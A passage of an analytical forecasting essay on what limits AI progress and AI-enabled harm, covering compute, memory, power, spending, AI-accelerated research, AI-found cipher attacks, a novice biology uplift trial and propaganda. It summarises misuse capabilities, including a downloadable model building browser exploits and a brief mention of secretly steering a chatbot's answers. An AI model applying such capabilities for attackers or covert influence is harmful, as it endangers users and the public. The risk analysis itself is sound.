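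Power stations are cheap compared with the chips they supply. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use that kilowatt cost about $17,000. The main difficulty is time. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transformer can take two years to arrive, a connection to the American grid has recently taken about five, and a transmission line takes about ten. A developer who generates electricity on site avoids waiting for the grid connection and the transmission line.

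### Memory ran short first

An AI chip contains a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's parameters close to the processor. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins them. Epoch's 2024 report noted that packaging was scarce and that suppliers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026. Processors were not scarce, since the 2 million H100s that Nvidia might ship that year would take up only about 5 percent of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

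That diagnosis held up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names packaging and HBM, not processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. In June 2026, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reported that the bottlenecks were affecting cloud prices and businesses' access to chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) treated memory as the limit and used projected HBM shipments alone to calculate how many AI chips the industry could build. A July column by Chuang (2026) was headlined *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*.

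Memory makers had raised HBM output partly by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory. This eased the shortage for AI companies but left less memory for computers and phones.

Electricity also became scarce, but growth continued. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that consumption had jumped despite worsening bottlenecks, which had set off a scramble for solutions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre by mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. This already exceeded the bottom of the range that Epoch had given for a single site in 2030. However, New Carlisle needs about 1,600 watts for the computing power of one H100,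 barely less than the 1,700 needed in 2024, so the efficiency gains assumed in the calculation don't come automatically with every new site.

AI can grow this fast because it still uses a small part of the world's electricity. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that all AI chips sold so far need just over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The IEA expects world electricity demand, for all purposes, to rise by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, after 3 percent in 2025 (Industrial Info Resources, *IEA*, 2026). AI's power needs can keep growing 2.4-fold a year for only a short time in a system that grows this slowly.

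Developers responded much as Epoch had expected. xAI brought gas turbines to its Colossus data centre in Memphis instead of waiting for the grid. On-site generation is now common enough for the IEA to give it a chapter in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, which also says new gas plants will help meet the demand. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once.

The memory shortage does not show that Epoch was wrong to expect electricity to become a limit before chips. Epoch ranked the constraints on the largest single training run in 2030, whereas the shortage limited how many AI chips anyone could buy in 2025 and 2026. A company can give one training run priority on its chips and let its customers wait, so a chip shortage may not limit the largest run.

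Training compute has stayed close to Epoch's path. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, gives about 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just under that. But Grok 4 had already used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, so the record among runs with public estimates has only doubled in more than a year. This is consistent with the start of a slowdown, but two models are too few to establish one.

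### Using arithmetic to save memory

A faster processor often doesn't speed up a model limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this effect for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

To produce one token, the rack has to read all the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. One reading serves every user in the batch. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens this adds up to about 869 milliseconds, however many people are waiting. Each user then adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading back their own conversation, and about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic if their question was 8,000 tokens long. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so for B users

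time = max(869 + 0.5 × B, 1.5 × B) milliseconds.

With 100 users, reading from memory takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so memory is the bottleneck and a processor twice as fast would not help. With 2,000 users, reading takes 1,869 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 3,000, so the processor is the bottleneck and faster memory would not help. The bottleneck switches at 869 users, even though the machine and the model stay the same.

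Engineers can reduce how much data chips read from memory by doing more arithmetic. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes extra arithmetic but fewer readings of the parameters, and it raises the rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Kimi K2.6 also stores each conversation in compressed form, which roughly quadruples one part of the arithmetic but greatly reduces reading. The elasticity of substitution between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is therefore well above zero. Both techniques still require enough memory to hold the parameters.

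Hardware has changed in the same direction. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Agents gain a lot from better memory because they work through long documents and long histories of their own actions. A forecaster who counted only operations per second would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents by almost half.

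But demand has grown faster. In May 2026 Epoch found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was rising about tenfold a year. It expected prices for the best models to rise and ordinary users to shift to smaller models. Token counts are a rough proxy for demand, since nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models processing the tokens, and some of the demand exists only because tokens have become cheaper.

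Growth rates can also mislead about which input is scarce. Chen (2026), in *Breaking AI's memory wall*, reports that memory bandwidth is growing more slowly than processor performance. But in Epoch's May figures, total bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and total compute 3.4-fold. The two may measure different things, since Epoch adds up all the chips in use. Even if Epoch's figures are the better guide, an input that grows quickly from a low base can remain the limit for years.

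### If spending stops growing

So far, companies have overcome each shortage by spending more. *Slowdown After 2028* bases its case for a lasting slowdown on the claim that they will not be able to do this for much longer.

Nesov calculates that the leading training systems became about 160 times more powerful between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Cheaper computing contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and bigger budgets contributed the rest. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov puts OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, due in 2026, at $22 to $28 billion. If costs kept growing at this pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He finds the 2028 figure just plausible, and the 2030 figure very unlikely unless AI has become enormously more profitable by then.

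Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4 remains. The number of years that a 2,000-fold increase takes is

years = ln(2,000) ÷ ln(g),

where g is the growth factor per year. With g = 3.55 the answer is 6 years, which takes the increase from 2022 to 2028. With g = 1.4 it is between 22 and 23 years, so the next increase of that size would last until about 2050.

This limit is harder to get around than memory or electricity, because new factories, power stations and chip designs all cost money. Nesov doesn't expect such a slowdown, which would also require that no other advance transforms the business, but he says he can't confidently rule it out.

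Several readers thought Nesov had overstated the slowdown. One argued that competition should reduce Nvidia's profit margins. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60 percent of the cost of a system. Removing them would multiply the compute a given budget buys by 2.5, which at growth of 1.4 times a year saves 2.8 years out of 22. A fall in margins before 2029 would speed up the boom and make the later slowdown look sharper.

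Another reader, starting from chip production, attributed recent growth to better chips (1.35 times a year), more chips (1.65) and a rising share of them in the largest run (1.5), which multiply to about 3.3. The share can't keep rising indefinitely, since no run can use more than all the chips. He expected chip production to keep growing 1.3 times a year and chips to improve 1.2 times a year, for a total of about 1.55. Nesov reached the same number differently, by assuming that the largest AI companies' budgets would grow about 1.1 times a year. At 1.55 times a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and ends in 2045, only five years from Nesov's original estimate.

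A third objection strengthens his case. Chip designers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on chips levels off, the yearly factor of 1.4 may shrink too.

The argument about revenue is the most serious because everything else depends on revenue. Going by today's technology giants, Nesov supposes that a moderately useful AI could earn a company about $100 billion a year. An AI that could do much of people's work would compete for a share of the world's wages, which run to tens of trillions. One reader replied that investors can look at what last year's data centres earned before they pay for the next ones, so they don't have to guess which level of revenue to expect. A forecaster should therefore predict revenue and check the prediction every year.

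Spending showed no sign of levelling off in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to about $640 billion. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the price of a training system. They still support Nesov on timing, because this growth will end within a few years unless revenue becomes gigantic.

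Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the industry's for now because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use started at a quarter of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over three years, around the date when Nesov expects the money to run out.

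Better training methods would offset part of such a slowdown's effect on capabilities. A threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result is within the range that Bengio and colleagues report. Including that reduction, effective compute now grows about 3.55 × 3, or 10.7 times a year, and would still grow 4.2 times a year after the slowdown. A 2,000-fold increase in effective compute would then take a little over five years instead of three, whereas the same increase in compute alone would take 22 years instead of 6. This estimate probably understates the slowdown's effect, since researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. One of Nesov's readers guessed that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would halve after two or three years. He also expected a lag, so that a slowdown in compute in 2029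 would become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

### Delays, slowdowns and walls

Relieving one shortage usually uncovers another. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, describes this for substrates, the small boards that connect an AI chip to the rest of the machine. A lack of materials held up substrate production first, and then a lack of equipment did. Someone who tracked only the materials would have thought the problem was solved, but for companies waiting for chips it was closer to a single long shortage. The new constraint still limits output, though usually at a higher level than before.

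The table shows the cumulative effect of a series of such shortages. It starts with compute at 1, growing fourfold a year, and interrupts that growth in three ways.

| What happens | Compute after 6 years | Compute after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 4,096 | about 1,050,000 |
| Three shortages in the first 6 years, each stopping growth for 6 months | 512 | about 131,000 |
| Growth falls to 1.4 times a year after year 3 | 176 | about 675 |
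| Growth stops for good after year 3 | 64 | 64 |

Three separate shortages that each stop growth completely delay everything by a total of a year and a half, so a risk forecast for year 6 arrives halfway through year 8. If growth instead falls to 1.4 times a year, compute takes more than 15 years to reach the same level, and if growth stops permanently, it never does. During a shortage, the curve is as flat in the second row as in the last, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve which row applies.

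He can learn more from the cause of the shortage. A shortage of packaging or memory lasts about as long as it takes to build and equip a factory. A shortage of transmission lines can hold developers back for a decade unless they generate their own power. A shortage of money resembles the third row, because cheaper chips would still allow some growth every year. Among the limits in this section, only latency looks like a hard limit. Epoch places it at least fifteen times above the largest training run it expected for 2030, and redesigned networks might get around it.

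Which of these is most important also depends on the type of harm. Li and Bye calculate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best models. If the danger comes from the number of agents, a memory shortage directly reduces it. Other harms require very little compute. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a chip shortage made compute ten times as expensive, each attack would cost about $10,000, which many criminals could still afford.

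## Human skill and labour as the limit on AI research and on misuse

Forecasters often expect a shortage of skilled people to limit harms that need little computing power. Few people can break a cipher or build a virus, and a propaganda campaign needs writers who know its audience. AI research also depends on specialists, so a forecaster who treats their labour as the limit on progress will expect AI to improve slowly. Whether these forecasts hold now depends on how much of the specialists' work AI can do.

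### The feedback loop in AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI does part of the research that improves AI. Better training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same compute produces a more capable model, which then helps researchers find still better methods. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort.

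They call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up even when nobody adds more people or compute. This requires

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the last term is 0.065 ÷ 0.01, or 6.5. The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

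Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 20 percent more productive. The resulting 20 percent rise in efficiency adds 1.3 points, which lead to another 1.7, so each round of gains is larger than the last. If the new model makes research only 10 percent more productive, the following rounds add 0.65 points and then 0.42, and the gains shrink toward zero.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the older model, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. That is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, which also covers only their own work. If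 labour and compute each count for half of research, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and each point was worth just over 4 percent.

The average may hide a recent increase. By autumn, Anthropic staff estimated their speed-up at about twelvefold, three times the earlier figure. If the two surveys are comparable, the speed-up grew by more than 15 percent per point unless the company's internal models gained about eight points or more between them. The threshold is also uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If they measure the same thing, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 percent, and 9 percent could already be enough.

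A loop below the threshold can still add to risk. At 9 percent a point, each point a company gains by buying more chips eventually leads to about 2.4 points in total, because 1 + 0.585 + 0.585² + ... ≈ 2.4.

### What AI research could run short of next

If AI removes the shortage of researchers, the leading candidate for the next bottleneck is compute for experiments. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into testing ideas, and a company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for those tests to run.

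Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether more labour can make up for less compute in AI research. They fitted a constant-elasticity formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, compute and labour are substitutes. They are complements in another version that accounts for the growing size of the best models, so a shortage of compute would hold research back.

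The disagreement comes from how one counts experiments. Suppose a company gets ten times as much research compute, but its largest model also grows to need ten times as much. The company can run ten times as many small experiments, but no more full-size ones. Those who think small experiments predict how large models behave will prefer the baseline version. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A company could also give teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive but far more conclusive.

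Data could also become the limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and better practice problems. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but AI may be able to help design the practice problems.

Research also depends on judgement about which experiments are worth running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does its existing research tasks more efficiently from AI that takes on tasks only people could do before. When the tasks complement one another, efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the work that only people can do. But AI has made measurable progress on judgement. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in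 April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.

AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call such a bounded speedup a growth spurt, and extrapolating it would repeat the mistake of extrapolating the bottleneck that came before it.

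### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's data show

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that the pace of well-defined tasks had doubled, and it tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

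The estimate of the pace is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the benchmark analysis. It drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check the finding about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

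Mowshowitz also recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, although Greenblatt would be right if the true figure were at the bottom of METR's range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

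The 80 percent is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, compute was already part of the limit, and restricting it would slow AI research more than METR's figure suggests.

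Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output need not have risen as much, but METR's Thomas Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

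AI research still needs people for some tasks, according to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder coding tasks for the software that runs models.

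This unevenness can limit how much agents speed up a team. Suppose a team divides its time equally between the checks and the coding, hands everything to agents, and redoes whatever they get wrong. People still do 21 percent of the checks and 75 percent of the coding, or 48 percent of the original work, so the team works about twice as fast as it did without agents. Perfect agents for the checks would raise that to only 2.7 times as fast, while agents as good at the coding as they are at the checks would raise it to 4.8 times. The real gain is smaller, because someone has to find out which results are wrong.

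### Finding flaws in ciphers

Security work is a cleaner test, because finding a flaw in a cipher depends mostly on specialist skill. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

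The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher running it had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to break, so the attack harmed no one.

The AI cost about $1,700 an hour, more than most human experts charge, and this figure understates the average cost of a discovery if other attempts found nothing. But it gave the researcher, within days, skill that they did not have. A forecaster who compared only hourly rates would have missed this, much as the wages of Fairbairn's riveters were little help in predicting the effects of their strike. The price is also likely to fall. If it drops five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI very roughly estimates for a fixed level of performance, the same work will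 cost $10,000 to $20,000 in mid-2027.

People were still useful for deciding what was worth attempting. On another project, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, Claude at first replied that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for something new. This guidance took only a few short messages, so the need for it would do little to prevent misuse.

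Checking the results has become a larger burden than finding them. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could verify the HAWK attack much more easily because they could run it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography. This limit restrains defenders more than criminals, because criminals can only use attacks they can run, and running an attack shows whether it works without a proof.

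### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI can supply a manual skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks used a harmless virus to model steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

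Four novices with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Experts had predicted 27 percent and experienced forecasters 12 percent. They had overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, and had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

The trial recorded only nine successes and had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35. That would raise a baseline success rate of 6.6 percent to about 9 percent, or to about 16 percent at the top of the range. Participants with AI got further through most procedures, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so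 about six days sooner.

Bad advice from the models, as well as a lack of manual skill, seems to have held the novices back. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But growing cells, which experts had thought depended on personal teaching, turned out easier than expected. Novices had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct many of those errors without anyone becoming more skilful in the laboratory.

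The trial is therefore good evidence about the models from mid-2025 and much weaker evidence about those from late 2026. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer errors and that people are getting better at using AI, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. But their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project. Someone working alone would face obstacles that the trial left out, so a forecaster can't simply raise the estimate in line with benchmark scores.

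### Propaganda and its audience

Many forecasters made the opposite error about influence campaigns. They expected language models to multiply the harm from propaganda because the models write fluently at almost no cost, but that follows only if a shortage of writers had been limiting the harm.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disputed this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false stories were already plentiful and that most people saw few of them. The minority who read a lot of misinformation did so mainly because of strong political loyalties or distrust of institutions, and producing more of it would not change that. They were equally sceptical about better fakes, because a propagandist could already present an old photograph as new, and about personalised messages, which had shown limited effects.

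Suppose a campaign has 10,000 followers who each read at most five of its posts a day. It can get at most 50,000 views a day, whether it posts five times or 500. To have more influence, it needs more followers or more persuasive posts.

The supply of text has grown enormously since 2023, as the Pew estimate of AI's share of new web pages shows. Yet Bengio and colleagues' survey of the evidence in early 2026 found that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. In experiments, AI-written messages could change beliefs as effectively as human-written ones. Scarce attention would explain this contrast, because experimenters pay their participants to read. But the contrast is weak evidence for that explanation, since investigators may miss the most successful campaigns, and a method that few people have tried could still be powerful.

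Attention does not limit every kind of deception. A swindler who spends weeks winning each victim's trust can handle only a few victims at once, so having AI write the messages increases the number of victims. Chatbots already have their users' attention, so anyone who could secretly influence a popular chatbot's answers would not need to find an audience. A forecast based on the reach of social media posts would miss that route.

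### Why AI replaced some skills and not others

| Work | How soon a failure shows | What AI has taken over | What still limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Minutes for code, weeks for a large experiment | Much of the coding and some choices of experiment | Compute, and work that is hard to check |
| Finding flaws in ciphers | Hours, if someone can run the attack | Much of the specialist's search | Review of attacks that nobody can run |
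| Novice biology, with mid-2025 models | Days or weeks | Some of the planning and instructions | Wrong advice, practice and laboratory time |
| Influence campaigns | Often never | Most of the writing | Attention and trust |

Fast feedback seems to explain most of the difference between ciphers and biology. When a computer can test each attempt, developers can train models on the task, and users can throw away the failures. A method that works 1 percent of the time is good enough for someone who can run hundreds of attempts. A novice with time for only ten laboratory attempts would have less than a 10 percent chance of success with the same method, and each attempt would use up materials.

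AI research involves both fast and slow feedback. Agents can test a piece of code at once but may have to wait weeks to learn whether an idea works in a large model. This delay makes judgement valuable, because a researcher who can run only a few large experiments has to choose them well.

Feedback doesn't explain the influence campaigns. AI replaced the writers about as completely as anyone had predicted, but the harm did not grow in proportion because the supply of writers had not been the main limit on it. A forecaster therefore has to show both that AI can do the work and, separately, that a shortage of people to do it was limiting the harm.

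The limit set by human skill can also ease without better models. An automated laboratory would need less manual skill and could run many attempts at once, which would make biology more like the search for software flaws. Hong and colleagues say their result does not extend to such tools, so a forecaster who relies on the trial should track the spread of automated laboratories as closely as new model releases.

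## Putting the chance of a substitute into the forecast

Studying a bottleneck rarely settles whether it will last until the date a forecast covers. It is better to make one forecast in which the bottleneck lasts and another in which someone finds a way round it, then weight the two by their probability. Forecasters often assume one of these outcomes instead.

### From separate cases to one probability

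Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that AI will have a certain dangerous capability by the end of 2030, and a shortage of one input is holding it back. Developers would need about two years to build the capability once they had a substitute for that input, so the substitute would have to be in wide use by the end of 2028 for them to finish in time.

| Case | Weight (chance of the case) | Chance of the capability by 2030 | Product |
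|---|---|---|---|
| The limit holds | 0.4 | 10% | 4% |
| A substitute comes late | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| A substitute comes in time | 0.4 | 60% | 24% |
| Forecast | | | 33% |

Even if the limit holds, there is some chance that the capability will be developed, because the forecaster may have overestimated how much of the input it requires. If a substitute arrives in time, the chance is higher but still well below 100 percent, because something else may run short next.

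Moving 0.2 of weight from "the limit holds" to "in time" raises the forecast to 43 percent. Someone who assumed the limit would hold would have said 10 percent, and someone who assumed a substitute would have said 60. These two could agree on every probability in the third column and disagree only about the weights. If the forecaster publishes the whole table, readers can use their own weights.

To set the weights, the forecaster lists the candidate substitutes and estimates the chance that each one works at all and the chance that it is ready by the deadline if it does. A candidate with a 50 percent chance of working and a 60 percent chance of being ready by the end of 2028 if it works has a 30 percent chance of arriving in time. Lead times matter most for candidates that need factories or permits.

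The list also needs an entry for a method that nobody has named yet. Suppose major new methods appear in a field at random, about once every eight years. The chance of at least one in the next three years is then 1 − e^(−3/8), or 31 percent. The forecaster multiplies this by the chance that the new method replaces this particular input and is ready soon enough, which may leave only a few percent. Over twenty years the probability should be much larger, as Nordhaus's table of replacements for oil suggests.

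### Candidates that fail together

A long list of candidates can make a substitute look more certain than it is. If three candidates each have a 30 percent chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 30 percent. With the weight on "late" fixed at 0.2, the forecast for the capability is 46 percent in the first case and 28 percent in the second.

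Real candidates usually fall between full independence and full dependence. Two substitutes for human-written text, model-written text and practice on problems, both work best where something can check the output. Suppose developers have a 50 percent chance of finding a way to check answers in the relevant subject. If they find one, three candidates each have an independent 60 percent chance of working. Otherwise, none works. Each candidate still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 percent.

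Adding a fourth candidate that needs the same check raises the chance that at least one works to only 49 percent. Adding one with the same 30 percent chance that doesn't need the check raises it to 63 percent. So the forecaster should ask what could make every candidate fail at once, and look hardest for one that could still work if that happened. Candidates may also compete for the same money, so that one success makes the others less likely. In that case, assuming independence understates the chance that at least one works.

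### The curve that levelled off too soon

When forecasters know too little to list candidate substitutes, they tend to default to either extending the trend or predicting that it will level off. METR's time horizons provided a public test of both approaches in early 2026.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. Such a curve has the form

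horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (date − midpoint))),

where r sets how fast it rises. It looks exponential at first, is steepest at the midpoint and then flattens out. The best fit had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

A curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and METR gives 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The fitted curve therefore implied a ceiling of about four hours.

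OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared, according to *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a commentary from FAI, an American think tank. Later that month, METR added models to its chart, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*), three times the implied ceiling. METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but that model was not among the 15. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve by itself.

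Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a list of plateaus predicted too early in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The others are repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off, and yearly forecasts that solar power would stop growing. He argues that every exponential trend ends eventually, but seldom just when someone is analysing it.

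Ge and colleagues had claimed less than this suggests. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of it were, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They also fitted a second model, which multiplies two technologies together:

horizon ∝ base model × (1 + c × reasoning).

Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the parameter c sets how much reasoning adds. The estimated midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. This version stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026, then levelled off.

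The exponential forecast was also too low. A horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025, doubling every seven months, would be less than three hours in February 2026 and about four in July. The horizon measured for Opus 4.6 was far above both. But METR (2026) had revised its estimates in January and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, 50 minutes becomes about 14 hours in a year, close to what METR measured for Opus 4.6. For this forecast, choosing which years to extrapolate from mattered as much as choosing between a trend and a plateau.

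No plateau had appeared by November either. According to Newsroom America, METR found that month that improvement was still exponential on some tasks. A later version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the original claim and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Why the better fit predicted worse

On the 15 models, the S-curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. But Ge and colleagues measured the error on the same data they had used to fit the curve, which favours any curve flexible enough to follow the latest points. They also minimised errors in the horizon, not in its logarithm as METR does, so a few recent models with long horizons largely determined their result. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair for these reasons.

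A fairer test is to hide some of the data, fit each candidate curve to the rest and check which one best predicts the hidden points. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does this for four measures of AI capability. Three of them, including METR's, show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. But this test still compares the curves only on past data, so it would not reveal a limit that AI has not yet reached.

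There is a reason why a plateau is so hard to see coming. On an S-curve,

growth rate = r × (1 − level ÷ ceiling).

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90 percent as fast as on an exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50 percent as fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human completion times change METR's doubling time by up to 10 percent, so a 10 percent slowdown could easily go unnoticed. Getting from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes about 3.2 of the original doubling times, or a little over a year if the doubling time is four months. A forecaster who checks the trend only once a year could miss most of the slowdown until the growth rate has halved.

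### When to expect a trend to end

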